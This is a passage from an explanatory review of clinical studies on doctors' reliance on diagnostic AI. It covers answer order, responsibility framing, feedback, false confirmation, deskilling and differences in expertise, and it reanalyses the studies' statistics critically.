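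Physicians in the AI-first group saw the AI's analysis before they wrote their own. Those in the AI-second group wrote their answers using ordinary references, pasted them into the AI and then kept or revised them. The AI could also summarize where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and criticize each diagnosis. Graders scored the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the proposed next steps without knowing which group an answer came from.

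| | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Enjoyed working with the tool | 96% | 98% |
| Found the collaboration valuable | 100% | 95% |
| Would use it in their daily job | 96% | 95% |
| Became more confident in their list of diagnoses | 96% | 97% |

Physicians using only ordinary references scored 75%, so both orders helped. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of physicians who used it. The 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on final diagnoses and next steps alone.

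Physicians who had to give a diagnosis before using the AI didn't rate it noticeably lower than those who used it first. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask doctors for a first diagnosis, but almost everyone liked the tool, so the ratings had little room to differ. The physicians were volunteers, each tried only one order, and Everett and colleagues suspect that many already had a good opinion of AI. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* also found no significant difference in trust by order among its 48 physicians.

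Everett and colleagues didn't measure how often physicians followed wrong advice. The closest they came was comparing answers before and after the AI's input in the AI-second group. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12, nearly always by a single point out of four. The AI-first group had no earlier answers to compare, so nobody can tell how often the AI led those physicians away from a better answer.

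An unexpected drawback of the AI-second order was that the physician's answers apparently influenced the AI, even though it had instructions to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time if the AI had received the physician's answers first, and 3% of the time if it hadn't.

Suppose a doctor wrongly suspects a kidney infection and tells the AI. If the AI also lists a kidney infection, she may take this as independent confirmation, even though it partly reflects her own suggestion. Software could avoid this by completing its analysis before it receives her diagnosis and hiding the result until she has entered hers.

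### The cost of committing first

Doctors who commit to a diagnosis may also hold on to it when they shouldn't. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined six simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals gave a diagnosis, saw AI advice and then gave a final answer. The participants read knee MRIs, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and three kinds of endoscopy images. In most of the simulations, the AI was right about 80% of the time.

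Accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points on average (95% interval 1.9 to 5.1). When the AI's answer differed from theirs, clinicians switched to it only 28% of the time. The rate ranged from 13% for knee MRIs to 44% for spinal X-rays.

Underreliance was more common than overreliance. When the advice was wrong, the odds that clinicians would give up a correct diagnosis were only about a fifth of the odds that they would keep it. But they were also more likely to keep a wrong diagnosis than to change it when the advice was correct. This fits the idea that answering before seeing the advice reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. However, clinicians answered first in every simulation, so they might have been just as resistant to the advice if they had seen it first.

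Cabitza and colleagues also calculate a score for appropriate reliance, which averaged only 28%. This score understates how appropriately doctors relied on the AI. When a doctor and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate only if the AI's agreement makes her more confident. A doctor who was already certain can't become more confident, so her correct diagnosis lowers the score.

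The simulations included no ratings of helpfulness. Cabitza and colleagues use clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses as a stand-in for satisfaction, and that confidence rose by 2.8 points on a 100-point scale. The spinal X-ray study had the largest gain in accuracy (9.4 points) and the smallest gain in confidence (0.7). The study is too small to establish a pattern, with seven specialists reading 12 images each, but it is a reason to doubt that confidence shows how much the AI helped.

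### Who is responsible for a mistake

A doctor's willingness to check should also depend on the consequences she would face for a mistake. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (July 2026), Liu and Wu varied these consequences by telling physicians different things about who was responsible for the diagnosis. They analyzed data from 96 licensed physicians, 24 in each of four groups, who diagnosed ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam. Each physician gave a first diagnosis, saw advice and reasons from GPT-5.2, and could revise the diagnosis if the advice differed from it.

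One group read that the physician was fully responsible, and another that the physician and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. A "dynamic" group received reminders about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI. The control group had no special arrangement.

| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 15.0 points |
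| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 19.3 points |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 38.3 points |
| Reminder at disagreement (dynamic) | 71.7% | 4.0 points |

The dynamic group was 12.5 points more accurate than the control group (95% interval 4.3 to 20.7). The shared group was 9.6 points less accurate, though this difference could be due to chance (P = .07). Its physicians' confidence was clearly further from their accuracy, presumably because they were overconfident.

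Physicians' ratings did not distinguish the group with the highest final accuracy from the group with the lowest. The shared and dynamic groups both reported less mental effort and more effective collaboration than the others. They also agreed with the AI more and revised their diagnoses more often, with no significant difference between the two groups, yet their final accuracy differed by 22 points. The results don't separate revisions towards correct advice from revisions towards wrong advice, so they can't show how much of the gap was due to overreliance.

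Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made physicians less vigilant, although they didn't measure how responsible anyone felt. This would fit the cost-benefit account, since a doctor has less to lose from a mistake if someone else takes half the blame. But then making physicians fully responsible should have improved their accuracy, and it didn't. Perhaps the control group already assumed they were fully responsible, as physicians usually are in practice.

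The reminders appeared only when there was a disagreement, so unlike the 30-second wait in the food experiment, they didn't slow down every case. The study had 24 physicians per group and ten exam-style cases, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Liu and Wu also warn that physicians may start to ignore the reminders after seeing them often.

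## Why continued use may not correct a favourable view

Most of the experiments described so far were short. A doctor who uses the same AI for months might lower an overly favourable opinion of it, but only if she learns about its mistakes.

### What a doctor would need to know

When an AI calls a small nodule on a lung scan harmless and the doctor agrees, she has to find out what the nodule was to learn whether the AI was right. If she finds out two years later, she also has to remember or look up what the AI advised. Even then, she can't tell whether the AI misled her unless she knows what she would have said without it. She would have a record of this if she had been required to enter her own answer before seeing the AI's.

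People can adjust their reliance quite quickly when they see the right answers. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants saw the right answer after taking a language model's advice, and within a few rounds they matched their reliance to the model's accuracy. According to the paper, such feedback may be rare outside the laboratory. People mostly ask language models about things they don't already know, which makes errors hard to notice.

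Feedback also seems to help doctors judge their own diagnoses. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* describes an experiment in which 125 Dutch interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. Some learned whether each diagnosis was right, some also learned why, and the rest got no feedback. All of them then diagnosed another 10 X-rays without feedback. On those 10, the match between confidence and accuracy (R², where 1 would be perfect) was 0.05 for interns who had received no feedback, 0.12 for those who had learned only whether they were right, and 0.19 for those who had also learned why. The interns who got feedback also became more accurate, so it isn't clear that they became better at knowing when they were wrong. Even after immediate, explained feedback on 20 cases in a row, the match was still weak.

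A doctor would also need a fair number of cases to judge an AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 85% of the time, she should see about 3 mistakes in 20 cases with known outcomes, but there is an 18% chance that she will see one or none, which would make the AI look at least 95% accurate. If she learns the outcome for only one patient in ten, she will need 200 patients to collect those 20 cases.

### Why clinics rarely provide it

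Some diagnoses are never settled. An emergency clinician interviewed for *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* described often treating patients "empirically", in case they had pneumonia. Another said that a clear X-ray doesn't necessarily rule out pneumonia. If the AI suggests pneumonia and the patient recovers on antibiotics, the AI appears to have been right, although the patient may have had a virus that would have cleared up without them.

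In other cases, the doctor learns the truth only if she acts on a suspicion. If the AI flags a harmless lump and she orders a biopsy, she will probably know within days that it was a false alarm. If it passes a cancer as normal and she sends the patient home without a biopsy, another hospital may find the cancer years later. She will therefore learn more about the AI's false alarms than about the cancers it misses, and could become annoyed by its warnings while trusting it too much when it reports nothing wrong.

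Hospitals could collect reports of AI errors more systematically. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) calls for ways to report errors, such as polyps that detection software fails to mark, without adding much to doctors' work. It also notes that some doctors become reluctant to use AI after seeing it make mistakes, so the errors they notice can lower their opinion of it. But a doctor can't report a polyp that she and the software both missed.

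### When the doctor and the AI make the same mistake

Without the right answers, people may judge an adviser by how often the adviser agrees with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) sets out a model of this habit and explains why it can be sensible. If two people answer yes-or-no questions independently, their rate of agreement is:

**Agreement = A × B + (1 − A) × (1 − B)**

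Here A and B are the shares of questions that each of them gets right. A doctor who is right 80% of the time would agree with a 90% accurate AI on 74% of cases, and with a 70% accurate AI on 62%. The better AI agrees with her more often, so agreement is a useful clue to an AI's accuracy.

Agreement is not a reliable clue to accuracy when the doctor's and the AI's mistakes aren't independent. Suppose another AI is right 80% of the time and makes exactly the same mistakes as the doctor, so it agrees with her on every case. If she went by agreement, she would prefer it to the 90% accurate AI, even though it could never correct her. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the clinicians and the AI agreed at first on 690. Both were wrong in 70 of those, which would have looked the same to the clinicians as the 620 in which both were right.

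*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) describes a study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals used AI to assess the risk of recurring ear infections. When the AI repeated a physician's mistake, almost none of the physicians changed their minds. Rosenbacke called this "false confirmation", and it accounted for two-thirds of all the errors in the study. The physicians had already made these errors, so the AI didn't necessarily cause them, but it may have removed a reason to reconsider.

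False confirmation can also make the mistake harder to discover later. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* reports that doctors who are too sure of a diagnosis tend to stop considering alternatives too early, and that research has linked overconfidence to ordering fewer tests.

### Sixty patients whose recoveries contradicted the AI

Even prompt and complete results may not correct a favourable view. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 223 physicians evidence that an AI was wrong and tested whether they learned from it. The task was about treatment, not diagnosis, so the study bears only indirectly on diagnostic support.

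The researchers recruited the physicians online and asked them to imagine treating an invented disease with a drug still under development. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, half of whom an AI had classified as highly sensitive to the drug and half as low in sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

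The AI's labels were uninformative because the drug's effect was the same in both types. The drug was effective in the first experiment, with 105 physicians, and had no effect in the second, with another 118.

| | Drug that helped | Drug that did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 89.3% | 78.3% |
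| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Correct effectiveness rating for both types | 50 | 0 |
| Physicians' rating for "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Physicians' rating for "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' decisions made the AI's labels look accurate. They gave the drug to more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so more of those patients recovered (about 19 of 30, calculated from the table, compared with 14 of 30 in the other group). A physician who noticed only this difference would conclude that the AI could tell the two types of patient apart. To see the error, she had to compare the treated patients in each group, who recovered at the same rate of 70%.

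That can't explain the second experiment, where the gap between the two effectiveness ratings was just as large even though about 21 of 30 patients in each group recovered no matter what the physician did. Vinas and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate a treatment when they use it often and patients often recover. A physician who treated 23 of the "high sensitivity" patients would have seen about 16 of them recover, and may not have given enough thought to the untreated patients who also recovered. Physicians who gave the drug more often did rate it as more effective, especially for "low sensitivity" patients (r = 0.57), but this correlation may have arisen because physicians who already believed in the drug used it more.

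After the first experiment, physicians also rated how reliable the AI's classification had been. The average was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable", even though the labels had no value. Vinas and colleagues asked only once, so the physicians may have started with a higher opinion and lowered it. They dropped the question from the second experiment because physicians who thought the AI more reliable hadn't followed its labels noticeably more than the others. The ratings did correlate with a positive attitude to AI in general (r = 0.37), which suggests that they partly reflected opinions the physicians already held.

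The physicians may have had good reason to defer to the AI. They knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental or well tested. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and Vinas and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate bias from sensible deference. It's also unclear how much the AI mattered. In an earlier version of the study, members of the public followed labels in the same way even though the researchers hadn't attributed them to an AI. Still, the physicians saw an outcome for every patient within moments, which is far better feedback than most clinics provide.

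### Asking doctors to judge the AI without feedback

In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) tested whether making doctors stop and ask if an AI is right keeps them from trusting it too much. Twenty physicians in Japan each read 20 case histories, spending up to three minutes on each, and gave one to three possible diagnoses per case. Every history came with ten possible diagnoses from AI Monshin, a program that questions patients in the waiting room. The researchers chose the cases so that half of the AI's lists contained the correct diagnosis.

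Ten of the physicians also had to say, for each case, whether they thought the AI's list included the correct diagnosis. The "trust calibration" consisted only of this question. These physicians didn't learn whether their answers were correct, and they had no information about the AI's track record.

The question didn't improve their diagnoses. Physicians who answered it were right on 41.5% of cases and the others on 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their answers show how hard it was to recognise a bad list:

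| | Correct diagnosis on the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Physician thought it was there | 87 | 64 |
| Physician thought it was missing | 13 | 36 |

Physicians accepted 64 of the 100 AI lists that did not contain the correct diagnosis. They judged 61.5% of all lists correctly, compared with the 50% they would have scored by accepting every list. They made the right diagnosis in 54.5% of the cases where they judged the list correctly and 20.8% of the cases where they didn't. This doesn't mean that better judgement of the AI led to better diagnoses, since a physician who already knows what the patient has can easily check whether it is on the list.

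At the end, physicians estimated how accurate the AI's lists were. The typical estimate was 72.5% among those who had answered the question, which was meant to improve their calibration, and 45% among those who hadn't. Sakamoto and colleagues describe the higher figure as about 30% above the AI's real accuracy. It is 27 points above the AI's 45.1% accuracy on the 381 patients from whom the researchers drew the cases, and 22.5 points above its accuracy on the 20 cases themselves. The other group's estimate was close to correct. With ten physicians in each group, the difference between the groups could be due to chance (P = .12).

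If the difference is real, the physicians may have counted their own guesses as evidence, since they had no results to go on. They had answered "yes" for 151 of 200 lists (75.5%), which is very close to their final estimate of the AI's accuracy. Asking doctors to reflect on an AI's accuracy without telling them anything about it could strengthen whatever opinion they already have.

Sakamoto and colleagues planned, in a later study, to tell physicians the AI's accuracy in advance and warn them when they trusted it too much or too little. *Do as AI say* suggests having doctors practise on test cases selected to show where an AI does well and badly. They would then learn the correct answers, which clinics can't give them, though the paper leaves open how to design this practice.

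### Confidence when the AI is wrong

Doctors might still notice bad advice if it left them feeling less sure. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined this in a preprint, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, using their own software, ADIS. It underlines sentences in a child's records that match the official criteria for autism, counts them and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each read four real cases, two with ADIS and two without, and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation.

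| | Decisions | Correct | Average confidence (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ADIS | 42 | 66.7% | 1.09 |
| With ADIS | 42 | 57.1% | 1.33 |
| ADIS suggestion correct | 32 | 62.5% | 1.31 |
| ADIS suggestion wrong | 10 | 40.0% | 1.40 |

The fall from 62.5% to 40.0% is consistent with participants following wrong suggestions, but it is based on only ten decisions about two children and wasn't statistically significant. Those two children may also have been harder to assess.

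Leroy and colleagues write in their discussion that participants were "significantly more confident" with ADIS, but in their results they call this only a "strong trend", as the P value was .058, just above the usual cut-off of .05. They also appear to have treated all 84 decisions as independent, although each person made four of them, so the evidence may be weaker than the P value suggests.

Confidence was about as high when ADIS was wrong as when it was right. If that holds more generally, clinicians can't tell from their own confidence when the advice is bad. In practice, they would also be unlikely to discover the mistake soon, because autism often goes undiagnosed for years after someone first raises a concern, and a child whose doctor decides against a referral may wait even longer.

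Participants liked ADIS. Nineteen of the 21 thought most people would learn to use it very quickly, and 12 thought they would use it frequently. Leroy and colleagues conclude that clinicians perceive it as helpful, but their questions covered matters such as complexity and ease of use, not whether ADIS had improved a decision. Participants could hardly have known whether it had, since nobody told them which suggestions were wrong.

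### Losing skill without the AI

Long use could also make the doctor worse at finding signs of disease on her own, if she gets used to software pointing them out. This is a separate problem from overreliance, because it would show up when there is no advice to follow.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. After that, the software was automatically on for some days and off for others. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed Norwegian doctors before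 they had such software, while they used it and after the researchers removed it.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Before AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 31.5% |
| Later, without AI | 22.4% | 30.0% |

In Poland, unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who got used to the software became less motivated and less focused without it, but they didn't measure either. Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the software to 1,382 after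 it. Doctors in a hurry might look less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long the examinations took. They adjusted for several differences between the patients seen before the software and those seen after it, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, still considers such differences a major concern.

The Norwegian study found no clear change in unaided detection, but this doesn't flatly contradict the Polish result. The 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.82 to 1.11, so the data are compatible with a fall from 29.7% to about 26%. The less experienced doctors had also gained many months of practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the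 software.

Both studies counted what doctors found, and neither reported asking them to rate how helpful the software was. Detection rates also don't show how often doctors followed wrong advice, because they don't include what the software marked or missed in each examination.

A loss of skill could still make software seem more helpful than it is. After the Polish centres introduced AI, their doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used it and 22.4% when they did not. A doctor comparing her own results with and without AI would reasonably conclude that the software helped, although both rates were below the 28.4% recorded before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues think the same effect may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in earlier trials. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking, for each trial, whether the doctors working without AI had used it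 before.

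## Differences between specialists, other clinicians and lay users

Spotting a mistake in someone else's diagnosis takes largely the same knowledge as making a diagnosis alone, so a doctor who loses some of her skill at finding polyps also becomes worse at noticing when the software has missed one. People who know little about a disease therefore have the most to gain from an AI's advice, much as the doctors in Madrid gained most on the hardest cases, but they may also be the least able to reject it when it is wrong.

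Specialists are still at risk from overreliance because they have more correct diagnoses that wrong AI advice could overturn. Suppose that an AI is right on 80 cases in 100, a beginner on 60 and a specialist on 90, and that their mistakes are independent. Of the 20 cases the AI gets wrong, the specialist would get 18 right on average and the beginner 12.

| In 100 cases | Beginner | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
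| Only the AI is right | 32 | 8 |
| Only the person is right | 12 | 18 |
| Accuracy alone | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy if she accepts every suggestion | 80% | 80% |

The beginner can follow the AI blindly and still do much better than she would alone, but the specialist would do worse. Even if the specialist accepts all 8 useful corrections, she has to keep at least 10 of the 18 correct diagnoses that the AI contradicts to do as well as she would alone.

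Most studies of expertise report how far accuracy falls when the AI's advice is wrong. That fall depends partly on how accurate people were to begin with. If a group was already nearly always wrong, its accuracy will barely change however often it follows the AI.

### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested both lay people and doctors on diagnosing skin disease. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title. In the first experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on 10 of the 12.

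Each participant saw the AI's advice in one of four formats. One showed only the AI's prediction and confidence. The others added a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an older language model that can interpret images. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with participants' answers without the AI.

| Format | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
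|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Lay people seem to have followed the AI more often when it gave written explanations, without getting better at choosing when to follow it. Their average accuracy still rose from 69.7% to 75.8% across all formats, because the AI was usually right. If these effects held for other tools, written explanations would help more than predictions alone with any AI that was right more than about 58% of the time.

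Poor explanations also persuaded people. Three dermatologists scored the explanations for correctness and for how much they could support a diagnosis. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants did about 12 points better with a written explanation than with a heatmap, and about 9 points better than with similar images. Non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, according to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article from MIT's news office.

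Vague explanations are hard to disprove. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma and explained that one half of the mole didn't match the other. A lay person can confirm the mismatch from the photograph but may not know that some harmless moles are also uneven. Xu, quoted in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, made a similar point. Experts can test an explanation against what they already know, but less experienced users may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

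Lay people's confidence did little to protect them from AI errors. When the AI was wrong, written explanations weakened the match between participants' confidence and their accuracy. Zewe reports that people were more confident in their wrong answers when a language model had helped them.

### Physicians with little to lose

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice did a harder task. For each of 12 photographs, they typed in up to three diagnoses, with no list of options. The four main diseases included Lyme disease and a skin lymphoma. The AI was right about 80% of the time.

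Physicians working alone ranked the correct diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. The AI's advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice made no clear difference to their accuracy in any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise when the AI was wrong.

Another explanation is that physicians had few correct diagnoses to abandon. If they were right about one time in nine, most had none to give up on the two or three photographs where the AI was wrong. If half of the 153 answered before seeing the AI's advice, and were as accurate on those photographs as on the rest, a rough calculation suggests that wrong advice could have led them to abandon only about 20 correct diagnoses in total across four formats.

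The physicians weren't especially good at recognizing good advice either. When they used an AI that was right about 80% of the time, their first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time, and their three diagnoses included the right one about 60% of the time. They may have resisted bad advice partly because they resisted advice in general.

A fairer test of expertise gives the same task to people with less of it. The preprint already included 320 medical students for this purpose. A larger share of students than physicians were classed as deferential to the AI, but the difference was modest, at 6.7 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0).

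This is hard to interpret because Xu and colleagues call a participant deferential if she misdiagnosed every case that the AI misdiagnosed. A student who had never heard of the disease would get those cases wrong even without the AI. So better diagnosticians are less likely to be classed as deferential, even if they treat the advice the same way.

The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential people had been less accurate on their own (65.8% against 72.5% among lay people). Someone good at recognising melanomas is more likely to get at least one of the two misleading photographs right. This comparison would therefore show some gap even if the people who most need help were not the most easily misled, though they quite plausibly are.

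### What the physicians gained from explanations

Physicians improved most when they saw only the AI's prediction and least with written explanations, the reverse of the lay people's results. The difference was 8.1 points, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Zewe reports that clinicians "performed best" with the prediction alone. That is true of the averages, but it isn't strong enough evidence to justify removing explanations from a clinic's software.

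Written explanations did have one advantage for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI, and the improvement held even when the AI was wrong. This could protect patients even if it doesn't change a physician's first answer, because a physician who is unsure of a wrong diagnosis may order another test or ask a colleague.

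Whether physicians see the AI's advice before or after making their own diagnosis may also matter. When they saw written explanations first, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher, or roughly four people, given about 19 physicians in each combination of format and order. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. The preprint's abstract stated that seeing the AI's advice first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, but the published abstract, reproduced in Stanford University's *All Publications*, states only that seeing it first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

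Participants filled in questionnaires about working with the AI and the quality of its explanations, but the main results don't compare how helpful people found each explanation format. Xu and colleagues base their claim that lay people trusted written explanations more on how accurate people were when the AI was right. The study therefore shows who followed bad advice, but not whether those people also found the AI more helpful.

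### Radiologists who marked the AI down and followed it anyway

*Do as AI say*, published in 2021, collected ratings of diagnostic advice along with decisions on the same cases. The researchers gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. These physicians often read X-rays but have less training in it than radiologists. Each X-ray came with findings and a suggested diagnosis, which were wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts had written all of the advice, but half the participants believed it came from an AI and the rest believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

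For each case, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source and whether they would consult it again. The researchers averaged the answers into one quality score.

| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rating for wrong advice | about 1.0 point | about 0.4 points |
| Lower rating for advice labelled as AI | about 0.5 points | about 0.2 points (not significant) |
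| Accepted both wrong suggestions | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Rejected both wrong suggestions | 28.3% | 17.3% |

These figures imply that radiologists accepted about 50% of the wrong suggestions and the other physicians about 62%, so expertise helped only partly. Some physicians would have made the same mistakes without advice, but the study can't show how many because nobody read the X-rays unaided.

Expertise also made the ratings more informative. Radiologists lowered their scores for wrong advice by more than twice as much as the other physicians. Part of this difference is built into the score, since physicians who reject a suggestion will also say they disagree with it. Still, a hospital that wants to use ratings to find its software's mistakes would learn more from its radiologists than from its emergency doctors.

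Radiologists rated advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but they apparently followed it just as often. The label made no significant difference to their accuracy, so a low opinion of the AI did not protect them from its mistakes.

The researchers describe some physicians as consistently susceptible to wrong advice, but each physician saw only two wrong suggestions. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of accepting each one, about 25% would accept both and 25% would reject both. The actual results were close to this, so they give little reason to think some radiologists are much more gullible than others. None of the characteristics the researchers measured, including attitudes to AI, predicted who would be misled.

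Both groups were more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their wrong ones, so lower confidence could warn them of a possible error. The clinicians and trainees in the autism study lacked this warning because they were about as confident when the software was wrong as when it was right.

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) followed this up by testing 222 physicians in the experiment on marked X-rays described earlier. The marks clearly helped only the non-radiologists, raising their accuracy by 5.7 points and their quality ratings by 0.24 points. Radiologists' accuracy and ratings rose by less, and both increases could be due to chance.

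This study included only correct advice, so it can't show whether the marks would also have made physicians more likely to accept incorrect advice.

The radiologists' dislike of AI advice didn't reappear, so either their attitude had changed in two years or the earlier result was particular to the physicians who took part. The paper's abstract states that physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, but the results show no significant difference (p = 0.77). Radiologists were, however, 0.32 points more confident in their diagnoses if they believed the advice came from an AI.

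### More experience, but still misled

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues that compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The two groups started from nearly the same accuracy, so their starting points don't explain the difference. The very experienced radiologists were more resistant to wrong suggestions, but they still rated more than half of those mammograms incorrectly.

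*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 Swedish medical students and primary care doctors on middle-ear infections. Participants classified 21 photographs of eardrums as normal, acutely infected or having fluid behind them. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, this time with probabilities from an invented AI that was right on 18 of them.

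Every group improved overall. The most experienced doctors went from 69% to 80% and the least experienced from 61% to 73%. The three photographs with wrong advice gave a different picture:

| Clinical experience | Correct alone | Correct with wrong advice | Fall | Correct diagnoses abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 points | about 58% |
| 5 years or less | 40% | 24% | 16 points | about 55% |
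| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 points | about 52% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 points | about 47% |

In Hedman and colleagues' study, accuracy fell by 20 points among the most experienced doctors, more than in any other group. This contradicts their statement that these doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions".

The claim comes from a score for automation bias, which divides the number of correct diagnoses people abandoned after wrong advice by the number they kept. Hedman and colleagues treat a score above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people. The most experienced doctors scored 0.9, but they still abandoned 9 correct diagnoses for every 10 they kept, or about 47% of their correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong. The last column of the table gives this percentage for each group.

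By that measure, experience did help a little. The most experienced doctors kept a larger share of their correct diagnoses, but lost more points of accuracy because they had more correct diagnoses to begin with. A hospital should look at the share to learn who resists bad advice, and at the fall in points to estimate how many extra patients would get a wrong diagnosis.

Some of the abandoned diagnoses probably had nothing to do with the AI. Participants gave up 284 of 3,132 correct diagnoses (9%) even when the AI agreed with them, which suggests that they sometimes answered differently the second time. The wrong advice also covered only three photographs, which participants had already found harder than the others.

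### Dermatologists who hardly changed their minds

The specialists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* resisted the AI's advice most strongly. In this 2025 study, 223 dermatologists, with an average of 15 years' experience, each judged 24 photographs of skin lesions. They moved a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malign", saw where the AI would put it, and could then move it again. The AI was wrong on 5 of the 24 photographs, and the dermatologists knew its approximate accuracy in advance.

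Correct advice raised the dermatologists' accuracy by 3 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 7. The paper gives the overall change as 1% in one place and as a rise from 63% to 65% in another. Its counts of individual decisions show that accuracy rose from 63.9% before the advice (3,422 of 5,352 cases) to 64.9% after it (3,476 cases).

| | Cases | What the dermatologists did |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dermatologist was right at first | 569 | Kept the right answer in 487 (RSR of 86%) |
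| Only the AI was right at first | 1,384 | Adopted the right answer in 139 (RAIR of 10%) |

These specialists were fairly safe from overreliance, but they underused the AI. They lost 82 correct answers by following it and missed 1,245 corrections by not following it. Their final accuracy with its help was 65%, although the AI was right 79% of the time.

The scoring probably exaggerates how little the dermatologists used the AI's advice. Answers near the middle of the slider counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 on a malignant lesion got no credit for a large shift towards the right answer. But shifts this large were unusual, and on average the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's answer. They had also committed to their own answers first, which may have made them less willing to change them.

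More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and relied on it less. With its support, accuracy rose by 0.7 points among dermatologists with up to five years' experience and by 1.1 points among those with more, but the difference wasn't significant.

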